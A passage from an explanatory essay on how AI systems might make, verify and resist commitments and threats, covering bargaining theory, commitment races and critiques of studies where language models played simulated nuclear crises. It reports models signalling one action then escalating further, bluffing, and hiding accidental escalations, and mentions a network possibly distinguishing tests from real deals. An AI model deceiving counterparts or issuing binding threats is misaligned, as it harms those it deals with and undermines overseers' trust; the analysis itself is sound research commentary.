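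Leskelä's chains of partial trust, in which A and C check their agreements through B, might cost less. Agents could also sell one another evaluation services, so no one would have to build a central system. But longer chains are less reliable. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of two links is right 81% of the time and a chain of five only 59%. Errors may not be independent. If A trusts B because they share many components, the same trick may fool both.

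B also needs a reason to help. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing gains that rewards those who connect others. Suppose A and C can gain 1 from a deal, but only if B vouches for them. Under the formula, each of the three gets a third. If a second agent could vouch equally well, each intermediary would get only 1/12, and A and C would get 5/12 each. Competition leaves more of the gain for A and C, but it also makes a bribe to vouch falsely more tempting to an intermediary. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to plausible practical scenarios "shaky". Chains of vouching also can only extend trust that already exists.

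### What inspection gives away

Openness can hurt the side that allows it. In Schelling's example of a house sale, the buyer values the house at $20,000, and a seller who could read his mind would demand nearly that much. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes limiting this drawback by having an agent use a conditional commitment to decide whether to reveal its private information. The earlier $100 example shows how this could work. Suppose A knows of a flaw in B's software that raises A's chance of winning a fight to 80%. B thinks the chances are even and offers $50. A refuses, because fighting is worth $60 to it ($80 minus $20). A can't simply reveal the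 flaw, because B would repair it.

Instead, A's program could be written to reveal the flaw only if B's program is committed to accepting a split that matches the true odds and to not repairing the flaw first. A would then get $80 and B $20. If they fought, A would get $60 and B nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with such devices can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, meaning that no other outcome would have been better for everyone, even judged with all the private information. They also show how to write programs that do this, and no player can gain more than a small amount by submitting a different one. But A has to be sure that B's program is bound. If the program is an opaque network, all the earlier problems return, so a short program that handles only the disclosure would be easier to trust.

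Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider agents that can commit to forget what they learn. They model this as a pill that erases chosen memories and that others can see a player take. For AI agents, trusted hardware would replace the pill. A sale of information could work as follows:

1. Both sides use attestation to check the software that will handle the information, including its rule for deletion.
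2. The seller's information enters the protected environment, where the buyer's agent inspects it.
3. If they agree on a price, the buyer pays and keeps the information. If not, the software deletes it.

This addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that rival armies could use the same method. Each side's general could inspect the other's weapons and negotiate, but could not later use what he had learned to attack.

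Forgetting can also benefit the agent that forgets. In one of their examples, a seller meets the same customer on two days, and the customer values the product at the same amount, between 0 and 1, each day. If the seller will remember a purchase and raise the price, some customers hold back on the first day, and the seller earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A seller that visibly forgets can charge 0.5 each day and earn 0.5 on average.

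In another example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the vendor values at $2,000. If the vendor sees that the buyer has chosen to forget how the haggling is going, the vendor expects the buyer never to raise his $4,000 offer and accepts it. This is a new version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The power to forget can therefore support hard bargaining as well as honest trade.

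Schlegel and Sun analyse games and do not test a working system. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from trusted hardware by timing its operations or watching how it uses memory. A single hidden copy would defeat the scheme. Deletion also can't remove what the result reveals. If B's agent left the protected environment and recommended paying A $80, B would know that A had found something serious and could start looking for the flaw.

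### A checklist for judging a claimed commitment

1. Write down what the system will or won't do, for how long, and which machines, money or data the commitment covers.
2. Ask what the attestation measured and when. Check whether it covers the network itself or only a program around it, and who could forge the proof.
3. Find out which inputs can reach the network. If there are few enough, test them all. If not, ask whether the network could distinguish a test from the real deal.
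4. Decide before the inspection what a bad result will lead to, and stick to it.
5. Find out who can update the program, replace it or turn it off, and what they would lose by doing so.
6. List the copies, machines and other agents that could do what the program may not.
7. Look for earlier preparations in records and past behaviour. Where these can't settle the matter, attach the penalty to the harm itself, whoever causes it.
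8. If someone else vouches for the system, ask what they gain from doing so and whether the same trick could fool you both.
9. Agree on what the inspector may keep, and consider what the result alone would reveal.
10. Add up the remaining doubts. If a commitment has to pass four independent checks and each leaves a 5% chance of error, it is sound only about 81% of the time. Compare that figure with what a broken promise would cost, as with a bare promise.

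## Making, judging and resisting threats

A system that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose system A demands 3 units of computing time from system B and threatens to damage B's machines if B refuses. If A attacked, A would lose 1 unit and B would lose 10.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | 3 | −3 |
| B refuses and A attacks | −1 | −10 |
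| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |

If nothing binds A to its threat, B can safely refuse, because A would then lose 1 by attacking and nothing by backing down. If A has instead handed the attack to a program that it can't stop, B loses 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. If B weighs only this case, it pays, and A never has to attack. But if A knows that B has bound itself never to pay, a binding threat would only lead to the attack, and A would lose 1. A then does better to leave B alone.

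Usually neither side is certain what the other will do. If B thinks A will attack with probability p, B loses 10p on average by refusing, so it pays when p is above 0.3. A smaller demand can succeed with a less credible threat, since B would pay 1 unit to avoid any chance of attack above 10%. If B pays with probability q, a binding threat earns A 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, on average, so it is worth making whenever q is above 1/4.

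A's demand also contains a promise, because paying helps B only if A then leaves it alone. If A keeps repeating the demand, B will lose 9 after three payments and 12 after a fourth, and 12 is worse than the attack. A threatener may therefore collect nothing if it can't convince its target that it will stop.

B may also face threats from others. If A attacks, B loses 7 more by refusing than by paying. But if others are watching, and refusing now would spare B three later payments of 3, B still comes out 2 ahead.

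### Deterrence and extortion

People usually say a threat deters when it stops someone from doing harm and extorts when it makes someone hand something over, but the payoffs can be the same in both cases. Suppose B is about to take 3 units of computing time from A, and A threatens to damage B's machines if B takes them. The table above still applies if we measure payoffs from the outcome in which B takes the units. B loses 3 and A gains 3 if B gives in, while B loses 10 and A loses 1 if A attacks. Whether A is defending itself or extorting depends on who originally owned the computing time.

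Calling a threat extortion requires a baseline, meaning a view of what the target would or should have had without the threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick showed in *Coercion* (1969) that plausible baselines can conflict. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires.

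AI systems could easily have the same dispute. Suppose A has let B use its network for free for a year, and now says it will cut B off unless B pays. Judged against past practice, this is a threat, but if A owns the network and owes B nothing, A is just setting a price.

The distinction matters because a system that ignored every threat would be impossible to deter. But if A and B use different baselines, A may threaten B in what A considers self-defence, and B may refuse to give in to what B considers extortion. If both are committed to these responses, A attacks, even though each has followed a rule that sounds reasonable. Leskelä hopes that an arbitrator could refuse to help extortionists, but the arbitrator's builders would first have to agree on a baseline.

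### What a threat is worth

The demand of 3 was arbitrary. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) offers a way to work out how much A's threat should bring it. In his model, bargaining has four steps:

1. Each player chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree.
2. The players learn each other's threats.
3. Each independently demands a certain payoff.
4. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both carry out their threats.

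Nash assumed something forces the players to keep to their threats. Many pairs of demands form equilibria, so he introduced a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the players settle on the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement outcome, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. If they can transfer payoffs one for one, they each get half the gain from agreement.

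In the example, the disagreement outcome is −1 for A and −10 for B. An agreement avoids a combined loss of 11, a gain of 5.5 each, so A ends up with 4.5 and B with −4.5. B therefore pays A 4.5, half the difference between their losses from an attack.

Now suppose B can make a counter-threat that would cost B 2 and A 6 if carried out. The disagreement outcome becomes −7 for A and −12 for B. An agreement now saves each side 9.5, so B pays A only 2.5. That is 2 less than B would have paid without the counter-threat, even though neither side carries out its threat.

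In this model, a threat improves a player's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the player. Both sides therefore have a reason to spend resources on weapons they never expect to use. If A could raise the damage to B from 10 to 12, it would gain 1 more, so it would spend up to 1 on the improvement. That spending would be a pure loss for the two combined.

The equal split depends on both players following Nash's rule, and systems from different developers may not follow it. His players also state their demands after learning of the threats, so they can't commit in advance to ignoring the threats.

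### Refusing to pay

A refusal policy is a commitment not to give in to certain threats. Like the threat itself, it needs a commitment device to be credible. Once A's threat is binding, B would rather give in and lose 3 than refuse and lose 10, so A has no reason to believe a bare announcement that B never gives in. B could submit a program that A can read, appoint a delegate without the power to give in, or put its resources where it can't release them alone. A also has to know about the policy before committing to the threat.

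An AI system may be committed to rejecting unfair offers without anyone having planned it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that this could happen because training rewards the commitment, or because the system imitates people who behave that way. Developers might also add one deliberately. Such a commitment makes a system harder to exploit, but it can lead to war if the other side has a different idea of what is fair.

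When the policy fails to deter a threat, B loses 10 instead of 3. Suppose a target known to pay would face ten binding threats and lose 30 in total. A target that refuses comes out ahead only if it faces fewer than three, so its policy must deter more than 70% of threateners. Some may go ahead because they haven't heard of the policy or don't believe it. Others may attack to build a reputation of their own.

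If B would lose 1,000 from the attack, the policy would have to prevent more than 99.7% of threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point about the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which a full nuclear war might have been so bad that both governments would have preferred complete surrender.

B can reduce its expected loss by refusing only some of the time. A loses on average by making a binding threat if B's chance of paying is below 1/4. If B visibly binds itself to pay at random 20% of the time, A can expect to gain 0.6 from payment and lose 0.8 from attacking, a net loss of 0.2. If A attacks whenever B refuses, B loses 8.6 on average, compared with 10 if it always refuses. But B has to know fairly well how much A loses by attacking. If A lost only 0.5, it would gain 0.2 on average by making the threat. B could also adopt a surrogate goal, so that A's threats target something B cares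 little about.

A threatener may bind itself before the target has any policy. If A's attack program is already running, B can no longer deter A from setting it up, and B would lose 10 by committing to refuse, rather than 3 by giving in. B could have adopted a policy of refusing even threats that A committed to first. That policy works if A foresees it, but otherwise A loses 1 and B loses 10. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself before the other does.

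### Threats that the target won't check

B has to believe that A is bound before it gives in. Leskelä expects this to be harder for threats than for promises, because a target may refuse to check. She adds that human institutions also favour promises, since a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. A threatener could still bind itself without the target's attention, but she considers this unwise. In the example, A would lose 1 if B refused without looking.

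Refusing to look is another refusal policy, and it protects B only if A expects it. If the attack program is already in place, B would do better to find out and pay 3.

Simple automatic devices are the exception Leskelä identifies, because B can understand a bomb with a timer without studying A's neural network. This is worrying because the threats that need the least cooperation from the target may also be the crudest and most damaging.

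Her argument is also weaker if AI systems routinely inspect one another. A program that reads A's code to see whether A will cooperate may find a binding threat in the same code. B could limit this by having a separate attested program read the code and report only whether A is bound to keep a particular promise. A would then have to find another way to convince B of the threat.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

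Experiments can partly show how AI systems respond to threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but the software gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

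Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were less than about 50 points apart.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The margin is more lenient near the bottom of the scale than near the top. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then launched air strikes (60) would count as having kept its word, but one that announced a nuclear option and then took the next one up could count as having broken it, because the two could be 100 points or more apart.

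This complicates one of Payne's main findings, that Claude built trust at low stakes and then deceived its opponents at high ones. Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. The spacing of the options could explain part of that difference. Sorting turns by how extreme the action was also exaggerates the pattern, because an extreme action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the announced one.

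The signals also could not influence the opponent's move on the same turn. One passage in the paper treats them as communication within a turn, but according to the detailed description of the procedure, each side learned the other's signal only on the next turn. A model therefore had to make a threat about the future to put pressure on an opponent.

### Did the threats work?

Payne identified 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to follow through, so the overall rate mostly reflects how opponents responded to one unreliable threatener. But the rate was only slightly higher for Claude's 34 threats, at 29%.

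Nuclear-level actions had similar results. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 such actions, which included signals and strikes. They did so less often after actions at least as severe as a tactical nuclear strike. The paper gives that rate as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The count of conditional threats doesn't establish this, because it combines opponents that escalated with opponents that held steady. Threats may have worked on some of the opponents that held steady. If A threatens to retaliate against any further advance and B stops advancing, the threat has worked even though B has not de-escalated. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so on only 10% of those turns, a rate of 27% after threats would suggest that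 threats helped.

None of the models could bind itself to carry out a threat, so a target had little reason to give in. The rules also rewarded standing firm, since backing down tended to lose territory. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, based on the three games in which a model played itself. Claude's opponents generally rated it as credible, and its game against itself reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 was about as credible, and its game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini, the least credible model, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Credibility could plausibly speed up a conflict, since a player that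 is sure its opponent is about to escalate may want to act first. But the two games between credible models are very little evidence of this, because only one of them was fast.

GPT-5.2's changing behaviour is more useful to anyone judging a threat. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one of the deadline games, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional attack. Gemini forecast another conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out. But GPT-5.2 had bluffed on turns when it had less to lose by holding back, and on turn 19, with defeat approaching, it chose multiple nuclear strikes.

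### The models or the game?

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently. He also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. In one of these scenarios, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

An accident rule pushed the results further towards escalation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended, and only the model that made the move knew when this had happened. Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that one had been unintended. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals include the results of these accidents. As Payne explains,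 both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the models' training texts may explain the escalation. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that adversaries will believe their threats, and they discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from these texts might overestimate how ready people are to carry out threats.

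The rules of the game may matter more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. The two sides found ways out of the crisis, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in several ways, so they don't claim to know which difference was responsible. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, whereas every game in Payne's tournament had a winner.

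Larger studies avoid some of these problems but don't include an opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat, but fewer than 2% recommended nuclear use. This difference may reflect an intent to deter without fighting or a readiness to bluff. Single questions can't distinguish between these explanations because no opponent responds to the threat.

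Their results do show that a model's answer can change from run to run. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An observer who has seen a model carry out a threat once should therefore not assume that it would do so again. Fixed menus can also keep models from giving useful answers. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

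The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same English prompt and launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language of the prompt. Launching guaranteed victory with no downside, so the test can't show whether a model would carry out a threat that would harm itself. But tests in English may not reliably predict what a system will do when it reasons in another language.

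League and Dawson propose running a single model through the same scenario a few hundred times while varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu. With some additions, the experiment could also test whether commitment makes threats work. Some targets would receive no threat, some a bare threat, and some a threat locked into software that they could inspect. In other runs, the target would commit to refusing before the threatener decided what to do.

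## Timing commitments when demands may clash

The power to make binding commitments can leave both sides worse off than if neither had it. In the game of Chicken set out earlier, a system that visibly binds itself to stand firm gets 3, because the other's best response is to yield and get 1. Each system therefore has a reason to bind itself first. If both bind themselves to stand firm before either sees the other's commitment, both get 0.

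Suppose A and B can each either commit immediately to standing firm or wait. If only one commits, the other sees this and yields. If both wait, they have time to negotiate, and they agree that both will yield.

| | B waits | B commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A commits at once | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The choice of when to commit is itself a game of Chicken, with the same three equilibria as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each system commits at random half the time, so they crash in a quarter of games. Each averages 1.5, compared with the 2 it would get if neither could commit early. If B commits with probability p, A averages 3(1 − p) by committing and 2 − p by waiting, and these are equal when p is 1/2.

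A can't escape by giving up its own power to commit, because B would then commit and leave A with 1.

### Two demands for 60%

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems could commit to incompatible demands. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either can see the other's commitment.

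Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units, and a conflict would leave each with 10. If one commits to demanding 60 and the other sees this in time, the other accepts 40. If both wait, they get 50 each. In the mixed equilibrium, each system commits to its demand a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16 and receive an average of 47.5 units each.

Faster verification may not prevent clashes, because systems that want to be first won't lock in their demands at random moments. If both act at the earliest opportunity, they will clash however short the verification delay is. If each instead picked a random moment in a 100-day period, and verification took one day, they would clash only about 2% of the time.

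A moderate demand can also lead to a clash. If A has committed to demanding 50% and B to demanding 60%, the demands are incompatible.

### Commitments that may fail

These examples assume that a commitment always holds. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presented the first formal model of bargainers who don't know in advance whether they will be able to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model with a simpler rule for what happens when both sides back down.

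Two players divide a prize worth 1. They announce their demands at the same time, and if the demands are incompatible, each then learns its own cost of backing down but not the other's. That cost is either zero or more than the whole prize, so each player is either free to back down or stuck. If both are stuck, neither gets anything.

Suppose each player has a 40% chance of being stuck. If both planned to demand half, A could do better by demanding 0.75:

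| A | B | Chance | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Free | 24% | 0.75 |
| Stuck | Stuck | 16% | 0 |
| Free | Stuck | 24% | 0.5 |
| Free | Free | 36% | 0.625 |

When both players are free to back down, both do, and they split the difference. A averages 0.525, more than the 0.5 it would get by demanding half. B can't deter A by refusing to back down when it is free to, because that would lower B's own average from 0.325 to 0.3. An even split is therefore not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each player demands 0.7, they fail to agree 16% of the time, and each averages 0.42.

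If q is the chance that a player is stuck with its demand, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability q², so disagreement becomes more likely as commitments become more likely to hold. Dutta shows that if q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. If q is 0.9, the players may each demand 0.95 and fail to agree 81% of the time. Each then gets 0.095 on average, but neither gains by giving in at the start, because the other's demand would leave it 0.05.

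*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) shows that conflict can occur even when players know each other's costs. In its model, each side can attempt a commitment at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with a probability q that both sides know. If q is below 1, both sides attempt to commit to taking everything, and they end in conflict with probability q². This prediction assumes only that players rule out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and expect each other to do the same.

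To see why in a simple case, suppose q is 0.8, the two sides split the prize evenly if neither is bound, and the cost of an attempt is negligible.

| | B waits | B attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| A attempts to commit | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.18 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B attempts to commit and A waits, A gets something only when B's attempt fails. If A also attempts to commit, it gets everything when its attempt succeeds and B's fails. Each side therefore does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does.

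More reliable commitment devices make the outcome worse for both sides. Each side's average payoff is 0.455 when q, the probability that an attempt to commit succeeds, is 0.3, but only about 0.05 when q is 0.95. If attempts never fail, a side cannot gain by trying to commit against a committed opponent, and the model allows three outcomes. In two of them one side or the other takes everything, and in the third conflict is highly likely.

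Dutta finds that disagreement can disappear when the penalty for backing down can take any value from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides learn its value with almost no error after making their demands. A larger demand leaves the other side less to gain by giving in, so the other side is more likely to hold out. If both sides face the same penalty and either backs down, it is the side that demanded more. Each side then wants to make the smaller demand, and disagreement disappears. If the penalties are independent, disagreement disappears when they tend to be high.

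*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises earlier theory as finding that when everyone knows exactly what each side would lose by backing down, commitments may change who gets what but don't cause waste. A public deposit of a stated size is therefore probably safer than a lock whose strength only its owner knows.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

A clash may also lead to a long delay instead of immediate failure. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two sides that can each give in at any time. Each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always insists on the same share. A flexible side has reason to imitate a stubborn one, since revealing that it is flexible means giving in.

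*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin 2006), a set of lecture notes on the model, gives formulas for a simple case. Suppose A and B each demand 0.6 of a prize worth 1, each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and delay reduces the value of any share by 10% a day. A gets 0.4 by giving in, and waiting one more day reduces this by about 0.04. If B gives in, A gets 0.6, or 0.2 more. A is therefore willing to keep waiting if B gives in at a rate of 0.2 a day. The same applies to B, so in equilibrium both give in at that rate.

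A flexible player will not wait forever, because each day without a concession makes it more likely that the other side is stubborn. After about 23 days, only stubborn players are still holding out, and they will never agree. Both sides are stubborn in one case in 10,000. Delay causes the larger loss, since a flexible player expects only 0.4 from the contest and would have got 0.5 from an immediate even split.

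Demanding more weakens a player's position in this contest. If A demands 0.7 and B still demands 0.6, A has to give in immediately about 68% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance of meeting a stubborn player shrinks towards zero, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets more. If B loses three times as much from delay as A does, A gets three-quarters of the prize.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory by introducing stubborn types and found that people did imitate them.

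Stubborn players might not be rare among AI systems. A developer could deploy thousands of delegates that really can't change their demands. If each side had a 20% chance of being such a delegate, both would be stubborn in 4% of cases, and those pairs would never agree. A flexible system could also claim to be stubborn, so inspection might help, even when it confirms that the other side can't change its demand. A flexible player that knows this gives in at once and avoids the delay.

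### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that these incentives could push advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo's argument has five steps.

1. Some agents judge actions only by their expected consequences, and ignore whether someone created the present situation by bullying them. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists.
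2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, unless it has a reputation to protect. It also threatens others when it expects them to give in.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control one that learns of the commitment before making its own.
4. Each agent then has a reason to commit early and to avoid learning about the other. Learning what the other has committed to may lead it to give in.
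5. An agent that commits early knows less. It may bind itself to something incompatible with the other's commitment, or to something it would have rejected after more thought.

In the fourth step, a party can gain by knowing less about the other side, although knowing more is usually an advantage in negotiation. In the timing game, suppose B always checks what A has committed to before it acts, and A knows this. A commits to standing firm, and B gets 1. If B could visibly make itself unable to check, A's commitment would no longer influence it. Both would then commit without seeing each other's choice, and B would average 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium, even though the two would crash a quarter of the time.

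Kokotajlo explains that which commitment comes "first" depends on what commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that can accurately predict another's commitment may be influenced by it before the other has made it.

In his example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the product-maximizing outcome described earlier. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later the systems meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

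The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ a lot, even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 hours, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of what it could use, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A is committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 hours in total, and each considers its own demand fair and the other's extortionate.

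People rarely fight such wars over small disagreements, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might, because an AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, which no person can do. Others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and a powerful system may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He says that he holds these strong claims weakly and isn't certain commitment races will be a big problem.

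### Would capable agents see the trap?

A system intelligent enough to bind itself should also be able to foresee a clash. Kokotajlo accepts that it would weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early. But that advantage would still push it to commit sooner than is best for both sides, perhaps when it is less wise than it would later become. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model gives good reason to take this seriously, because its players understand the game perfectly and still end up in conflict.

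The best evidence for optimism comes from experiments with people. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide €12. The first player made a final offer, which the second could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the first got €2 and the second got nothing. In one version, both could simultaneously commit to a minimum share before the offer. If they were self-interested, the first player should have ended up with €2 and the second with €10. Instead, most commitments were close to an even split, and in later rounds the pairs lost almost nothing to disagreement. Without commitments, they still lost a significant amount because the second player often rejected low offers.

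In this experiment, the power to commit improved bargaining. But €6 each was an obvious way to split €12, and the participants seem to have cared about fairness. AI systems trained on human writing may also favour splitting money evenly. That preference would not help much in the computing-time example, where two reasonable rules differ by 17 hours.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, offers a more general solution for superintelligent systems that negotiate by simulating each other. Its premise is that a system can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other side. Since neither system can influence the other before then, each should choose a moderate demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

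The post also proposes making the punishment proportional to the overlap. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small mistake loses them 6% of the pie instead of all of it. If each side demanded 60%, both would end up with 20%, and if each demanded two-thirds or more, both would end up with nothing.

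Within four days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the first part of the argument. A system could add an exception to its commitment to give in to an opponent that had made itself immovable without foreseeing the exception. If systems do this, an opponent that blindly makes itself immovable wins after all, and the race may start again, even though the exception seems harmless because it can't encourage an opponent that doesn't know about it. The author still thought proportional punishment might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

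### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned which situation it is in, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. This seems to remove the reason to avoid information. Suppose A discovers that B has committed to standing firm in Chicken. An ordinary agent would yield and get a payoff of 1, but an updateless agent might stand firm, because B would not have made the commitment if it had expected that response.

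As with refusing threats, A can deter B from committing by standing firm only some of the time. If A stands firm 40% of the time when B commits, B gets an average of 1.8, less than the 2 it could get by negotiating.

However, the policy depends on what A believed before it learned anything about B. If A always yields to a committed opponent, B will commit and A will get 1. Suppose that if A always stands firm, it gets 2 against an opponent that foresees this and negotiates, and 0 against one that commits regardless. Standing firm is then better if A thinks the first kind of opponent is more likely. If both systems reach this conclusion and both are wrong about each other, both get 0. Neither will change course when it finds out, because each deliberately chose a policy that such discoveries would not change.

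Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk also treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. Real agents can't work out every consequence of a policy in advance, so they still have to decide how long to think before adopting one. The theory therefore doesn't remove the race to commit first, although it could work well between systems that start with similar beliefs and the same idea of a fair outcome.

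### Commitments that give way in a clash

In the 60% example, each system could commit to its demand unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. If both did this, they would avoid the conflict. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a system might refuse to include this exception, because an opponent that knew about it could make a high demand and wait for the system to back down. In the timing game, a system whose commitment gives way to any other commitment gets a payoff of 1 against an opponent that commits unconditionally.

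Reducing the damage from a clash can also encourage more clashes. The table below varies only what each system gets when both commit in the timing game.

| Payoff to each if both commit | How often each commits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |

Making clashes less harmful can leave both systems worse off, because they commit more often. Raising the clash payoff from 0 to 0.5 has this effect if both systems know the payoffs and play the mixed equilibrium. This result does not justify making clashes catastrophic, because a system that underestimated the damage would commit too often. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave each agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

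Commitments could also expire. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides whose commitments each end at a random moment, after which that side can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and reach agreement once one of these ends. The faster commitments expire, the more equal the agreement is. Expiry therefore limits both the damage from a clash and the advantage of a tough demand.

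### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol gives every commitment a trial period. Its name comes from Chicken, because a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one chance to catch it as it comes back. It requires a register that everyone trusts, such as a blockchain, and works as follows:

1. A system publishes a commitment, and the register records the time. The commitment doesn't bind until a fixed period has passed.
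2. Before the period ends, the system submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. It reveals the decision only after the period is over.
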